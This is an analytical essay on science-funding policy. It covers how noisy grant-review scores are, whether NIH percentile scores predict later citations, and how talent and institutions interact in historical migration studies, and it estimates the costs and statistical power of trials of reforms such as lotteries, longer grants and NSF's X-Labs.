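In 2025 the UK Metascience Unit, the government's research unit for science policy, measured how much the consistency of scores depends on the number of reviewers. It had tried a system in which applicants review one another's proposals, which supplied far more reviews than usual. *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers per application to 0.7 with nine. A consistency of 0.4 is roughly the correlation to expect between the average scores of two separate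 panels of three reading the same applications.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed for tests with many questions, relates the consistency of an average to that of a single score. If *r* is the consistency of one reviewer and *k* the number of reviewers, the consistency of their average is

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Solving this for *r* gives the consistency of a single reviewer from the result for three:

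*r* = 0.4 / (3 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.18

With *r* = 0.18, the formula predicts 0.67 for nine reviewers, close to the 0.7 that the UK unit found. The table also shows estimates of how often two panels would make the same awards, assuming that each panel funds the best-scoring fifth of applications and that scores follow a bell curve. Two lotteries would agree on 20% of awards.

| Reviewers per application | Consistency of their average score | Share of one panel's awards that a second panel would also make |
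|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 38% |
| 9 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 18 | 0.80 | 65% |

With three reviewers, most winners would have lost if another panel had judged them. The medical school's scores were similarly noisy. Differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation in scores, and differences in how generously reviewers marked explained 19%.

More reviewers would reduce the noise but add a lot of work. NIH would need about 126,000 written reviews to give three to every R01 or equivalent application it received in 2025, and about 378,000 to give each nine. The UK trial spread this work among the applicants and also made decisions about three months faster. But applicants have a reason to mark down the competitors they review, and high consistency among reviewers would not show whether they all did this.

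The formula assumes that reviewers score independently, but members of an NIH panel score after hearing the assigned reviewers. Twenty people who have heard the same three critiques provide much less information than twenty people who each read the proposal independently. Discussion may also push scores down. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports two experiments in which 369 reviewers scored 97 real proposals, saw other reviewers' scores and could then revise their own. The researchers controlled whether those other scores were better or worse. Reviewers were more likely to lower their score after seeing worse scores than to raise it after seeing better ones. Whether the other reviewers came from similar or distant fields made no measurable difference.

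This asymmetry hurts proposals that reviewers disagree about. Suppose two reviewers each give one proposal a 6, but give another an 8 and a 4, so both proposals average 6. If the reviewer who gave the 8 lowers it to 6 after seeing the 4, and the other reviewer keeps the 4, the second proposal's average falls to 5 and it loses to the first. A funder looking for breakthroughs might have preferred the proposal that one reviewer thought was excellent. But this would be a bias against novelty only if reviewers disagreed more about novel proposals than about others, and Boudreau and colleagues found that they did not.

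### Whether better scores lead to better research

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong. The largest test of their judgment is a 2015 study by Li and the economist Leila Agha, which compared the percentile scores of 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers those grants later supported. Lower scores are better, and grants that scored about 10 points worse led to 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. This comparison is between grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, and it accounts for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. The reviewers had therefore learned something from the applications that was not in the applicants' CVs.

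Reviewers' scores were slightly better at predicting the most highly cited papers. Grants scored 10 points worse produced about 16% fewer papers among the most cited 5% of their year, 19% fewer among the top 1% and 22% fewer among the top 0.1%. If reviewers could recognise only safe, incremental work, their scores should have been worse at predicting the most cited papers.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now funds few applications outside that range. Among these grants, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time, compared with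 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that panels could identify the top fifth of applications and then fund some of them by lottery or according to the agency's priorities.

The two analyses are compatible because citations vary so much from grant to grant. In Li and Agha's sample, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A score 10 points better is associated with about 44 more citations, or 15% of the average. That gain is worthwhile for an agency that funds thousands of grants, but it is far too small to show which of two particular applications will do better. An applicant who misses an award by two points has good reason to think that luck decided it.

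Restricting a comparison to a narrow range of scores also weakens any correlation, just as height predicts success less well among professional basketball players than among the general public. But Fang and colleagues chose the range that matters for funding, since with success rates around 13%, panels now spend much of their effort separating applications that are all good. Smaller studies of grants from particular NIH institutes support their finding. One study of more than 400 renewals and another, co-written by Michael Lauer, of 1,492 heart, lung and blood grants found no correlation between percentile and productivity.

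None of these studies can settle whether reviewers reject novel ideas, because they all leave out the applications that NIH turned down. A panel that rejected every unusual proposal and then ranked the conventional ones well would still do very well on this test.

### NIH support for recent ideas

Another approach is to check which published research NIH funded. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science*, did this with a large collection of biomedical papers. They used "edge science" to mean work that builds on relatively new ideas, not work that combines old ideas in unusual ways. NIH had funded edge science more often than work based on older ideas, but papers that built on very recent ideas had NIH support less often than papers whose ideas had been around a little longer.

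Their working paper, *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?* (2018), attributed much of NIH's overall preference for newer ideas to its funding basic science more often than clinical research. It also found that NIH became less likely over several decades to fund work on the most recent advances, despite programmes meant to encourage innovation.

Mario Capecchi waited four years for NIH's reviewers to accept gene targeting, which fits this delay. But reviewers may not be the cause. A scientist who reads about a new idea has to collect preliminary data, write an application, wait for a decision and then do the research, so the first papers on the idea will tend to come from people using money they already have. Separating the effect of slow procedures from that of cautious reviewers would require comparing the ideas in funded and rejected applications from the same round, and published papers do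 not contain that information.

*Encouraging Edge Science through NIH Funding Practices*, a policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, describes the decline as part of a wider turn towards caution. Its evidence includes the rise in NIH grantees' median age from the thirties in the 1980s to the mid-forties. Cautious reviewing could explain this rise, but so could longer training or an ageing workforce. The brief also cites Li's two studies as evidence that panels have grown more risk-averse, but the studies' main results concern how well panels judge quality.

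### Reasons for reviewers to be cautious

A lower score for a novel proposal is not necessarily a mistake, because novel work fails more often. Ke and colleagues cite a study of patents in which unusual combinations of technologies drew fewer citations on average, but with more variation. A reviewer predicting the average result should therefore score such proposals lower, but a funder that wants breakthroughs cares more about the best results and may want the same proposals scored higher.

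The advantage of highly novel papers, about a 1.56% chance of reaching the top 1% against 1% for conventional papers, gives an idea of how much failure a funder could accept. Suppose every conventional project produces one paper, and a share *f* of novel projects produces none. A novel project then has the better chance of a top-percentile paper only if

(1 − *f*) × 1.56 > 1

which means that *f* must be below about 36%. If half of novel projects came to nothing, reviewers who preferred conventional ones would be choosing correctly even by the standard of major successes. Nobody seems to have measured *f* for the kinds of proposals that panels reject. This makes it hard to say how much of the penalty is bias.

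Public agencies also have to account for waste. A legislator can easily list expensive projects that failed, but nobody can list the discoveries an agency missed by being careful. An official who expects blame only for failed projects will lean towards caution, even if missed discoveries harm science just as much. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan draw the opposite conclusion from the same risks, arguing that high-risk, high-gain research is particularly suited to public money. An agency can act on their argument more easily if it reports results for a whole portfolio, because it can then show that one success outweighs many failures.

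Reviewers can also reasonably say that they can only choose among the proposals they receive. Scientists who expect a cautious panel may leave out their boldest idea. Li made a similar point about favouritism in *When the Experts Are Biased*, telling Love in an interview that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their research and applications. NIH's demand for preliminary evidence has much the same effect, because scientists who apply with nearly finished work have already chosen which risks to take and funded them with other money.

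Self-censorship is hard to measure. The Swiss finding that scientists with novel records were more likely to apply seems to count against it but doesn't rule it out, because those scientists could still have submitted safe proposals. To find out how often this happens, a funder could wait until the awards are settled and then, without telling the panel, ask applicants what they would have proposed if they had not needed to convince reviewers. If those projects are much more novel than the ones they submitted, changing how panels score proposals will achieve little until applicants believe the change is real.

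## Separating the effect of institutions from the supply of talent

Cautious review panels, short grants and dominant scientists could each reduce the number of breakthroughs, but even serious harm from all three would not show that science has plenty of able people. Whether more talent would help depends on how talent and institutions combine to produce discoveries. Two simplified cases illustrate this, where *T* is the amount of talent in a field and *Q* is the quality of its institutions.

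In the first case, output is the square root of talent times institutional quality, √(*T* × *Q*). Doubling talent multiplies output by √2, an increase of about 41%. In the second case, output equals whichever input is smaller, just as a factory with 100 engines and 64 car bodies can finish only 64 cars. If institutional quality is the smaller input, doubling talent adds nothing.

| How output is determined | Output at the start | Output if talent doubles | Output if institutional quality doubles |
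|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of *T* × *Q*, with *T* = 100 and *Q* = 64 | 80 | 113 (+41%) | 113 (+41%) |
| The smaller input, with *T* = 100 and *Q* = 64 | 64 | 64 (no change) | 100 (+56%) |
| The smaller input, with *T* = 64 and *Q* = 100 | 64 | 100 (+56%) | 64 (no change) |

Institutions matter in the first two rows, but there is talent to spare only in the second. A study showing that better grants raised output would rule out the third row, but it wouldn't distinguish between the first two. To tell those two apart, economists need cases in which the supply of able researchers changed sharply while institutions stayed much the same.

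Economists usually model research with a formula like the square root. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran quote the growth economist Charles Jones's warning that there is little reason to believe such formulas are correct. Their study examined one of the sharpest recorded changes in the supply of talent.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

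Soviet and Western mathematicians worked largely cut off from each other for decades and came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet authors published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, including 336 who settled in the United States. They were few compared with the 29,392 American mathematicians the study counted, but before emigrating they had published well over twice as many papers per person as the Americans.

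Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose fields resembled the Soviets' with those whose fields did not, before and after 1992. They measured resemblance by the correlation between each American's mix of fields and the Soviet mix. After 1992, annual output fell by 0.13 papers more for a mathematician with a correlation of 1 than for one with a correlation of 0. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. But hardly anyone had a correlation close to 1. The average thesis adviser had a correlation of 0.09, which implies a loss of about 3%.

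Among the quarter of Americans whose fields overlapped most with the Soviets', papers in the most cited 10% of their year also became about 18% less frequent after 1992. The drop for papers in the most cited 1% was about 11%, which could be due to chance. The evidence of displacement is therefore weakest for the papers most likely to be breakthroughs.

Borjas and Doran used the earlier careers of American mathematicians to predict that the Americans would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans published 8,875 and Soviet émigrés added 371, so the total was slightly below the prediction. In a second estimate, which ran to 2008, the combined total was 284 papers a year higher than it would have been without the émigrés. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran concluded that the émigrés had mostly filled a gap left by displaced Americans.

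The second estimate is too imprecise to show which toy case is right. In that calculation, the émigrés published about 433 papers a year, or 6% of the predicted total. If this is a fair measure of the talent they added, the square-root case implies about 213 extra papers a year, and the case in which institutions are the smaller input implies none. The estimate's margin of error runs from about −40 to 610, so it includes both values, as well as the possibility that the émigrés displaced nobody. The 1992–1999 comparison is stronger evidence against a large gain, but its predictions were poor. For the Americans least exposed to the Soviets, it predicted 901 papers a year, but they published 1,253.

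The evidence on why the newcomers displaced people is better. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in mathematics departments that award PhDs grew from 6,008 to 6,147, but it fell at the 82 leading institutions. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American departments, and all 54 refused. Mathematicians with less than ten years' experience who worked in Soviet-style fields became much more likely to stop publishing, while the effect on more senior mathematicians in those fields was small.

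American mathematicians did learn from the Soviets. The share of their citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled, and Persi Diaconis of Harvard found a collaborator who knew how to approach a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. But these ideas could not increase the number of academic posts. That shortage was an institutional constraint, and money for more posts would have relieved it. Making grant panels more open to novel proposals would only have changed who got the existing posts.

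### Émigré chemists and American patents

Chemists who fled Nazi Germany seem to have had a very different effect. In April 1933 the German government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and later extended the order to Austria. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those 93 later worked in the United States.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compared 60 US patent classes in which the émigrés had patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After the dismissals, American inventors obtained about 75 more patents a year in each émigré class than expected from the comparison classes, an increase of 31%. That figure excludes the émigrés' own patents.

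The émigrés might have joined fields that were already about to grow. To allow for this, Moser and colleagues predicted the émigrés' fields from the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when those chemists were unlikely to be planning for American conditions. They based a second estimate only on these predictions, and it rose to 71%. Antisemitic hiring may explain why the first estimate was lower, since it kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields. DuPont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish.

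The increase came from newcomers. Americans who were already patenting in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive, and may have become slightly less so. But the number of inventors entering those fields each year rose by 35% relative to the comparison fields, and about three quarters of the extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. This suggests that the émigrés drew new people into chemical invention rather than just moving existing inventors between fields.

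It is hard to believe that the 26 professors caused the whole effect. An extra 75 patents in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, though some patents may be counted in more than one class. The émigrés' co-inventors obtained only 568 patents in the whole period after 1933. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were part of a larger migration that included younger chemists, so many other refugees may have worked in the same fields. The émigré classes were also newer than the others, and new technologies may grow faster anyway. When Moser and colleagues allowed each class to follow its own earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant. The evidence for some gain is fairly good, but the 31% and 71% figures are not reliable estimates of what one more chemist would add.

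Incumbents as a group did not gain in either study of migration, so the two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Borjas and Doran's totals cover the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, so they leave out newcomers like those who produced the gain in chemistry. Among students, whom Borjas and Doran examined separately, those with a Soviet émigré adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but only about 3% had one. Students of Americans in Soviet-style fields did worse, and the rough net effect was a small loss. Newcomers to mathematics therefore do not seem to have made up for the displaced incumbents.

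### Losing scientists and losing buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the dismissals and the Allied bombing that destroyed university buildings affected departments' output. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss lasted, whereas losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

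Talent was therefore much harder to replace than buildings, at least in that period, when science relied less on expensive equipment than much of it does now. But the comparison does not cover grants, hiring rules or review panels. Many of the dismissed scientists also went on working elsewhere, so a department's loss was not always a loss to science as a whole.

Waldinger found that the loss of star scientists did much more damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. According to Moser and colleagues, his related work traced the lasting decline to weaker hiring and found no fall in the productivity of the colleagues who stayed. One able person's departure can therefore leave a department with less talent later, so it is hard to separate the effects of talent and institutions.

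Exceptional scientists also help people who work on similar ideas. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied the collaborators of 112 star scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After a star's death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. MIT News reported that the decline appeared only after several years and was not simply the disruption of current projects. The losses were more closely related to shared research interests than to social ties or working in the same place.

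This result is compatible with the later finding that outsiders published more in a star's subfield after the star died, because the same person can help collaborators and deter outsiders. A talented scientist may therefore add more to a field than their own papers if others can use the ideas, or less if others stay away.

Some shocks changed scientists' access to knowledge without removing the scientists themselves. The First World War and the boycott that followed cut many scientists off from foreign research. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on research from home. They concluded that the break in cooperation reduced basic science and its use in new technology. Output fell because scientists lost access to knowledge they needed to use their talent.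 This is good evidence that institutions matter, but by the reasoning in the toy cases, it doesn't show how much an extra scientist would have added.

Most crises change several things at once. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. They also found that about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, 22% of top universities had suffered physical destruction, and collaborations with Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40%. The 10% figure alone is not enough to determine how much each of these losses contributed.

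### Mathematical talent that never reaches research

Studies of migration follow people who were already scientists, so they miss talented people who never became scientists. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Because they didn't limit the sample to those who later succeeded, they could compare people with the same score who grew up in different countries.

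Each additional point on the 42-point score was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD and about 4% more citations. Gold medallists who earned a mathematics PhD were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as graduates of the top ten doctoral programmes. This multiple is imprecise because only about nine participants won the medal, but it supports the view that a very small group of exceptionally able people produces a large share of major advances.

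Among participants with the same score, those from low-income countries produced about 29% fewer mathematics papers and received about 43% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. These figures are converted from logarithmic coefficients, which would give 34% and 56% if read directly as percentages. Participants from low-income countries were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD.

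Equal scores may not mean equal ability. Students in poorer countries may train harder for the contest, or enter it mainly to win a university place. Agarwal and Gaule think training is probably better in rich countries, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. They also found no sign that medallists from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs, although medallists who are hard to find online may have valuable careers too.

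If participants from low- and middle-income countries had done as well as those from rich countries, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers and received about 17% more citations. This calculation assumes that the additional mathematicians would displace nobody, and it omits able children who never reached the contest. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the participants and 64% of the gold medallists.

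These results suggest that fewer people become researchers than have the talent to, partly because of institutions outside science. For example, a review panel cannot fund a mathematician who could not afford a doctorate. Only about 22% of even this exceptional group earned a PhD in mathematics, so fellowships or better pay might increase the number of able researchers even if the supply of talent stayed the same.

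### When more talent raises output

Added talent seems to have raised total output in chemistry, where the émigrés drew in new inventors. In mathematics, where the number of posts barely changed, it seems mostly to have displaced other mathematicians. Patents have no fixed annual quota, and companies could employ chemists whom universities would not. Arnold Weissberger, who could not find a university post in Britain, went to Kodak and patented there. Mathematicians who wanted to do research full time had fewer alternatives to a university post, and those who left for Wall Street usually stopped publishing.

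This pattern is plausible, but it rests on two episodes that differed in many other ways. They took place in the 1930s and the 1990s, and the studies measured different kinds of output. A stronger test would compare similar departments that received talented newcomers at the same time, some with money for extra posts and some without.

Displacement can still be worthwhile if the newcomers are better. Suppose a field has 100 posts and each holder has a 1% chance of a major discovery. If ten newcomers with a 5% chance replace ten of them, the expected number of discoveries rises from 1 to 1.4. Counting papers could miss this gain. But Borjas and Doran point out that the people displaced were often young, and that even their less interesting theorems might have led to better ones later.

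In alignment research as in mathematics, the benefit of recruiting therefore depends on whether there will be posts for the recruits and whether they are better than the people they replace.

### Harder ideas and longer training

Progress may also slow because scientists made the easier discoveries first, leaving problems that take more people and money to solve. This could happen even with good institutions and enough talent. Agarwal and Gaule cite evidence from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, first circulated in 2017 and published in 2020, that researchers' productivity has fallen sharply in a range of industries. When productivity falls, a field can grow rapidly and still produce the same number of major advances.

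Benjamin Jones made the related argument in 2009 that the burden of knowledge grows because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Researchers must train for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists depend more on teams. Able people would then spend fewer years doing original work even if every funder behaved perfectly.

In the formula *N* × *p* × *s*, harder ideas reduce *p*, each researcher's chance of a breakthrough, while worse institutions reduce *s*, the share of breakthroughs that they allow to happen. Suppose a field grows from 100 to 400 researchers but still makes 3 breakthroughs a decade. If *p* was initially 10% and *s* was 30%, then either *p* has fallen to 2.5%, *s* has fallen to 7.5%, or both have fallen by less. If only *p* fell, perfect institutions (*s* = 100%) would now produce 10 breakthroughs a decade, whereas if only *s* fell,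 they would produce 40. The field's record is the same in both cases, so the decline in breakthroughs per researcher is not enough to estimate how much reform would achieve.

Other evidence could help to tell the explanations apart.

| Evidence to collect | If ideas are harder to find | If training takes longer | If institutions are failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the same field under different funders | It slows under all of them | It slows under all of them | It slows most under the worst rules |
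| Age at first important discovery | No particular reason to rise | Rises | May stay the same while the first independent grant comes later |
| Effect of randomly giving similar scientists freer funding | Possibly small | Possibly small | Large, if grant rules are the problem |

The evidence from industry suggests that ideas are getting harder to find, because companies do not choose projects through NIH panels. But companies have their own reasons for avoiding risk, so a decline in both settings does not rule out institutional causes in either. Rising disruption scores in young or fast-changing fields are also consistent with opportunities becoming scarcer as a field ages. But young fields also tend to have fewer established scientists, so a better test would follow fields of the same age with different funders.

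The ages at which scientists make their discoveries could help explain why NIH grantees have grown older. If scientists now make their first important discovery later, longer training is a good explanation, particularly if the delay is greatest in fields where there is most to learn. If they make it at the same age as before but wait longer for their first independent grant, the delay is in the funding system. A researcher could check this by comparing when each scientist published a first highly cited paper and received that grant, although scientists may need the grant to make the discovery.

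Randomly assigned funding would give the clearest evidence on institutions because it leaves the problems and the scientists' training unchanged. A large gain would show that reform is worthwhile even if ideas have also become harder to find. A small gain would be less informative because the trial might have changed the wrong rule or ended too soon.

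## Choosing and trialling a different way to fund research

A funder planning a randomised trial must first decide which rule to change. Longer grants won't make reviewers' scores less noisy, and a lottery won't help a scientist whose money runs out before a slow experiment finishes. The table matches five faults with remedies that reformers often propose.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost | Usual failure |
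|---|---|---|---|
| Short grants discourage slow or uncertain work | Investigator funding | Fewer openings for new people | The money goes to scientists who were already secure |
| Scores near the cut-off are mostly noise | Partial randomisation: lots among applications that reviewers judged fundable but could not rank reliably | Loses what little the scores did reveal | Reviewers screen out unusual proposals before the draw |
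| Panels favour proposals that nobody dislikes | A "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund one proposal without the panel's agreement | Each ticket displaces a proposal that the panel preferred | Reviewers back friends or their own speciality |
| Outsiders cannot compete with established scientists | Money reserved for newcomers | Some stronger applicants lose out | Winners lose their funding at the first renewal |
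| The work does not suit a university laboratory | Independent teams, or programme managers who assemble teams | Tens of millions of dollars per project | One bad choice of goal wastes the whole sum |

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, recommended versions of most of these to the US president in *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026).

### What the remedies cost

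According to Kratsios, HHMI gives an investigator roughly $10 million over seven years, while a standard NIH project grant typically pays $250,000 a year. One investigator therefore costs as much as eight five-year project grants. Lengthening ordinary grants at the same annual amount would avoid that expense, but would still leave fewer openings for newcomers.

A lottery near the cut-off loses far fewer citations. Suppose 100 applications compete for 20 grants. The panel funds its top 10 and awards the other 10 grants by lottery among the applications ranked 11th to 30th. The lottery winners will rank five places lower, on average, than the applications ranked 11th to 20th, which would otherwise have won. Li and Agha found that grants scored 10 percentile points worse led to 15% fewer citations. If that relationship holds here, the 10 lottery grants will produce about 8% fewer citations,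 and all 20 grants together about 4% fewer. In exchange, the panel no longer has to rank 20 similar applications.

But a lottery does little about reviewers' bias against unusual proposals. One that they rank 40th never enters the draw, and one that they rank 25th has the same chance as the conventional proposals ranked near it.

Golden tickets are meant to rescue proposals that divide a panel. Kratsios describes a private Danish foundation that gives them to its reviewers and also hides applicants' names, which should make favouritism harder. A ticket helps if one reviewer loves a proposal that the others dislike, but not if every reviewer scores it slightly too low. In the medical school experiment, reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so tickets might mostly rescue controversial proposals rather than novel ones. Individual scores are also so inconsistent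 that one reviewer's enthusiasm may be mostly chance.

US law is another obstacle. A rebuilding.tech proposal for experiments at NIH notes that the law requires a majority of peer reviewers to approve every NIH grant, and suggests letting a new NIH centre waive this requirement. Without a waiver, NIH could still ask reviewers which proposal they would have used a ticket on, and check whether those proposals were unusually novel.

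Reserving money for newcomers requires deciding who counts as one. A fund for young researchers would exclude experienced scientists from other subfields, who made up most of the newcomers after a star's death. Kratsios favours early-career support, including more of the portable fellowships that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives to doctoral students. More than forty former fellows have won Nobel Prizes, and Kratsios writes that "the results speak for themselves." But NSF chooses promising students, so that figure does not show how much the fellowship helped them.

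Some projects, such as mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain, need engineers and permanent staff, but university laboratories rely heavily on students and postdoctoral researchers who soon move on. A focused research organisation is a non-profit that hires a professional team to remove one bottleneck, usually by building a tool or dataset for other scientists, and then closes. Kratsios describes such projects as needing ten to a hundred people for about five years. The planned closure discourages the team from becoming another incumbent, but leaves little time to recover if the founders chose the wrong bottleneck.

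Another option is to let individual programme managers choose the goals and assemble the teams, as the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) does. Kratsios credits DARPA with GPS, the internet and stealth aircraft. Like the stories about rejected Nobel winners, his list leaves out the failures. A poor manager can also do more damage than a poor reviewer, because the manager can misdirect an entire programme while the reviewer only shifts an average score.

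Kratsios also recommends fast grants and prizes. One private programme took 48 hours to decide on applications that took half an hour to write. Fast grants suit urgent or cheap experiments but give scientists no long-term security. A $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight led competing teams to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The losers paid for their own attempts, so prizes favour teams that already have money. Prizes also require a goal that the funder can specify in advance, and Kratsios accepts that they do not suit open-ended research.

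### British trials of applicant review and lotteries

The UK Metascience Unit has tested two of the cheaper reforms at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder. In one trial, applicants reviewed one another's proposals, a system known as distributed peer review. The process was 53–65% faster than UKRI's usual competitions and saved three months. If those percentages are reductions in time, the wait fell from about five months to about two.

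Of the applicants surveyed, 84% said that reviewing had expanded their knowledge of the field, and 88% said it had improved their grant writing. But 66.2% of those surveyed strongly or very strongly disagreed that the process would give their application appropriate reviewers, according to Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age*. They might simply have distrusted their rivals, or the applicants might have included too few specialists.

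The trial covered a single competition. Its results are good evidence that applicant review is faster, but they do not show that it chooses better research. The Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* reports that the government nevertheless plans to introduce it in all of UKRI's research councils. UKRI could draw lots to decide which councils adopt applicant review first, then compare them with the councils still using ordinary review.

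The unit also ran simulations and pilots of partial randomisation. It concluded that the evidence was "insufficient" to call the method a highly effective policy tool, which does not mean that lotteries do harm or have no effect. If scores near the cut-off contain little information, replacing them with a random draw should change the quality of funded research very little, and only a very large trial could detect the difference. The case for lotteries therefore depends more on whether they save reviewers' time and treat applicants more fairly.

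Lotteries may also change who applies. In 2022, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its small grants by lottery among applications it judged good enough. Applications then rose significantly, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers. A simulation that reruns an old competition with a lottery cannot capture this effect, because it includes only people who applied under the old rules.

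Funders can also test a reform without applying it to anyone. Stafford (2026) describes a shadow experiment, led by UKRI, in which agency staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed while normal review continues. If the predictions are accurate, funders could reject weak proposals early and save reviewers' time. If staff would have rejected some proposals that go on to win funding, funders will find out before any applicant loses a grant.

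UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit* reports a budget for the unit of £49 million from 2026 to 2030, which covers research grants, fellowships, and internal data and analysis. The unit's work includes large randomised trials, so it could help test longer grants. UKRI could choose winners in the usual way, then draw lots to decide which receive seven years of support instead of three to five, at the same annual amount. Both groups would have won the same competition, which removes the selection effect that makes HHMI's results hard to interpret.

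### Why breakthroughs make a difficult trial outcome

Even a well-designed trial of longer grants would struggle to show an effect on breakthroughs, because they are so rare. Suppose that 1% of papers from ordinary grants are top-percentile papers, and that longer grants raise the share to 2%. The number of papers needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

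where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. This gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

Of those 2,300 papers in each arm, only about 23 would be top-percentile papers with ordinary grants and 46 with longer ones.

The formula treats every paper as independent, but papers from the same grant share a scientist, a laboratory and often an idea. If each grant produces *m* papers and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 10 papers per grant and an assumed correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.45.

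| Rise in the share of top-percentile papers | Papers per arm if all are independent | Grants per arm after allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 340 |
| From 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 1,100 |
| From 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 | 6,200 |

A 50% increase would be a large benefit, similar to the more conventional estimate for HHMI. To detect it, NIH would need a trial of about 2,200 grants, or two fifths of the R01s and equivalent grants it awarded in 2025. Detecting a 20% increase would take more than two years' worth of awards. A smaller trial could easily find no significant difference even if the reform worked.

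The results would also arrive late. If scientists received five-year grants in 2027 and the funder tracked citations for ten years after the grants ended, the trial would finish in 2042. By then the funder would probably have changed its rules several times.

Trials should measure the number of top-percentile papers per scientist as well as the share of all papers that reach the top percentile. If a longer grant leads a scientist to write five papers with a 2% chance each of reaching the top percentile, instead of ten with a 1% chance each, the expected share doubles but the expected number stays the same.

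A trial is more practical if it measures less extreme successes. Detecting the same proportional rise in the share of papers that rank among the most cited tenth, from 10% to 15%, requires about 680 independent papers per arm instead of 7,700. A trial that scores each proposal for novelty can detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation with about 390 proposals per arm, before the funder makes any awards. The UK Metascience Unit is running a competition to find and validate AI-based measures of novelty, which could help.

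These outcomes test only part of the argument. If panels fund more novel work when they have golden tickets, that is evidence that the tickets reduce caution, but not that the extra work is worth funding. A funder could use the early results to drop reforms that change nothing, then follow the rest for long enough to count major successes.

### The American reforms as tests

US agencies made larger changes in 2025 and 2026, but the way they made them makes the effects hard to measure. Under its unified funding strategy, NIH ended paylines at all its institutes, so researchers have no institute still using them for comparison. They could instead compare applications that directors funded despite middling scores with those they passed over despite good ones, but they would need the exact scores and the directors' reasons. In October 2026, NIH was still considering whether to hide peer review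 scores, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 19, 2026* (2026). Even if applicants no longer see the scores, NIH could preserve them for research.

NSF's main experiment is X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme announced in May 2026 to fund independent teams of scientists and engineers. Its five topics include scientific instruments, quantum systems and the limits of computing. R&D World reported that the first phase would begin in December.

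Adam Russell, who runs the programme, told Ruiz (*A New Model for Science Funding*, 2026) that the aim was to fund teams rather than projects. Each chosen team gets a "phase zero" of about nine months to make some technical progress and work out what kind of organisation it should be. Russell used the phrase "Take us from disbelief to doubt", borrowed from DARPA, to describe the standard of evidence.

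Russell wants NSF to have several ways of organising research available, because nobody knows which will matter in a future with superintelligent AI. This case for X-Labs does not require them to outperform grants on average. It is a reasonable argument for trying a new method, but it could justify keeping almost any programme, however poor its results. NSF would still need to decide what evidence would lead it to close X-Labs.

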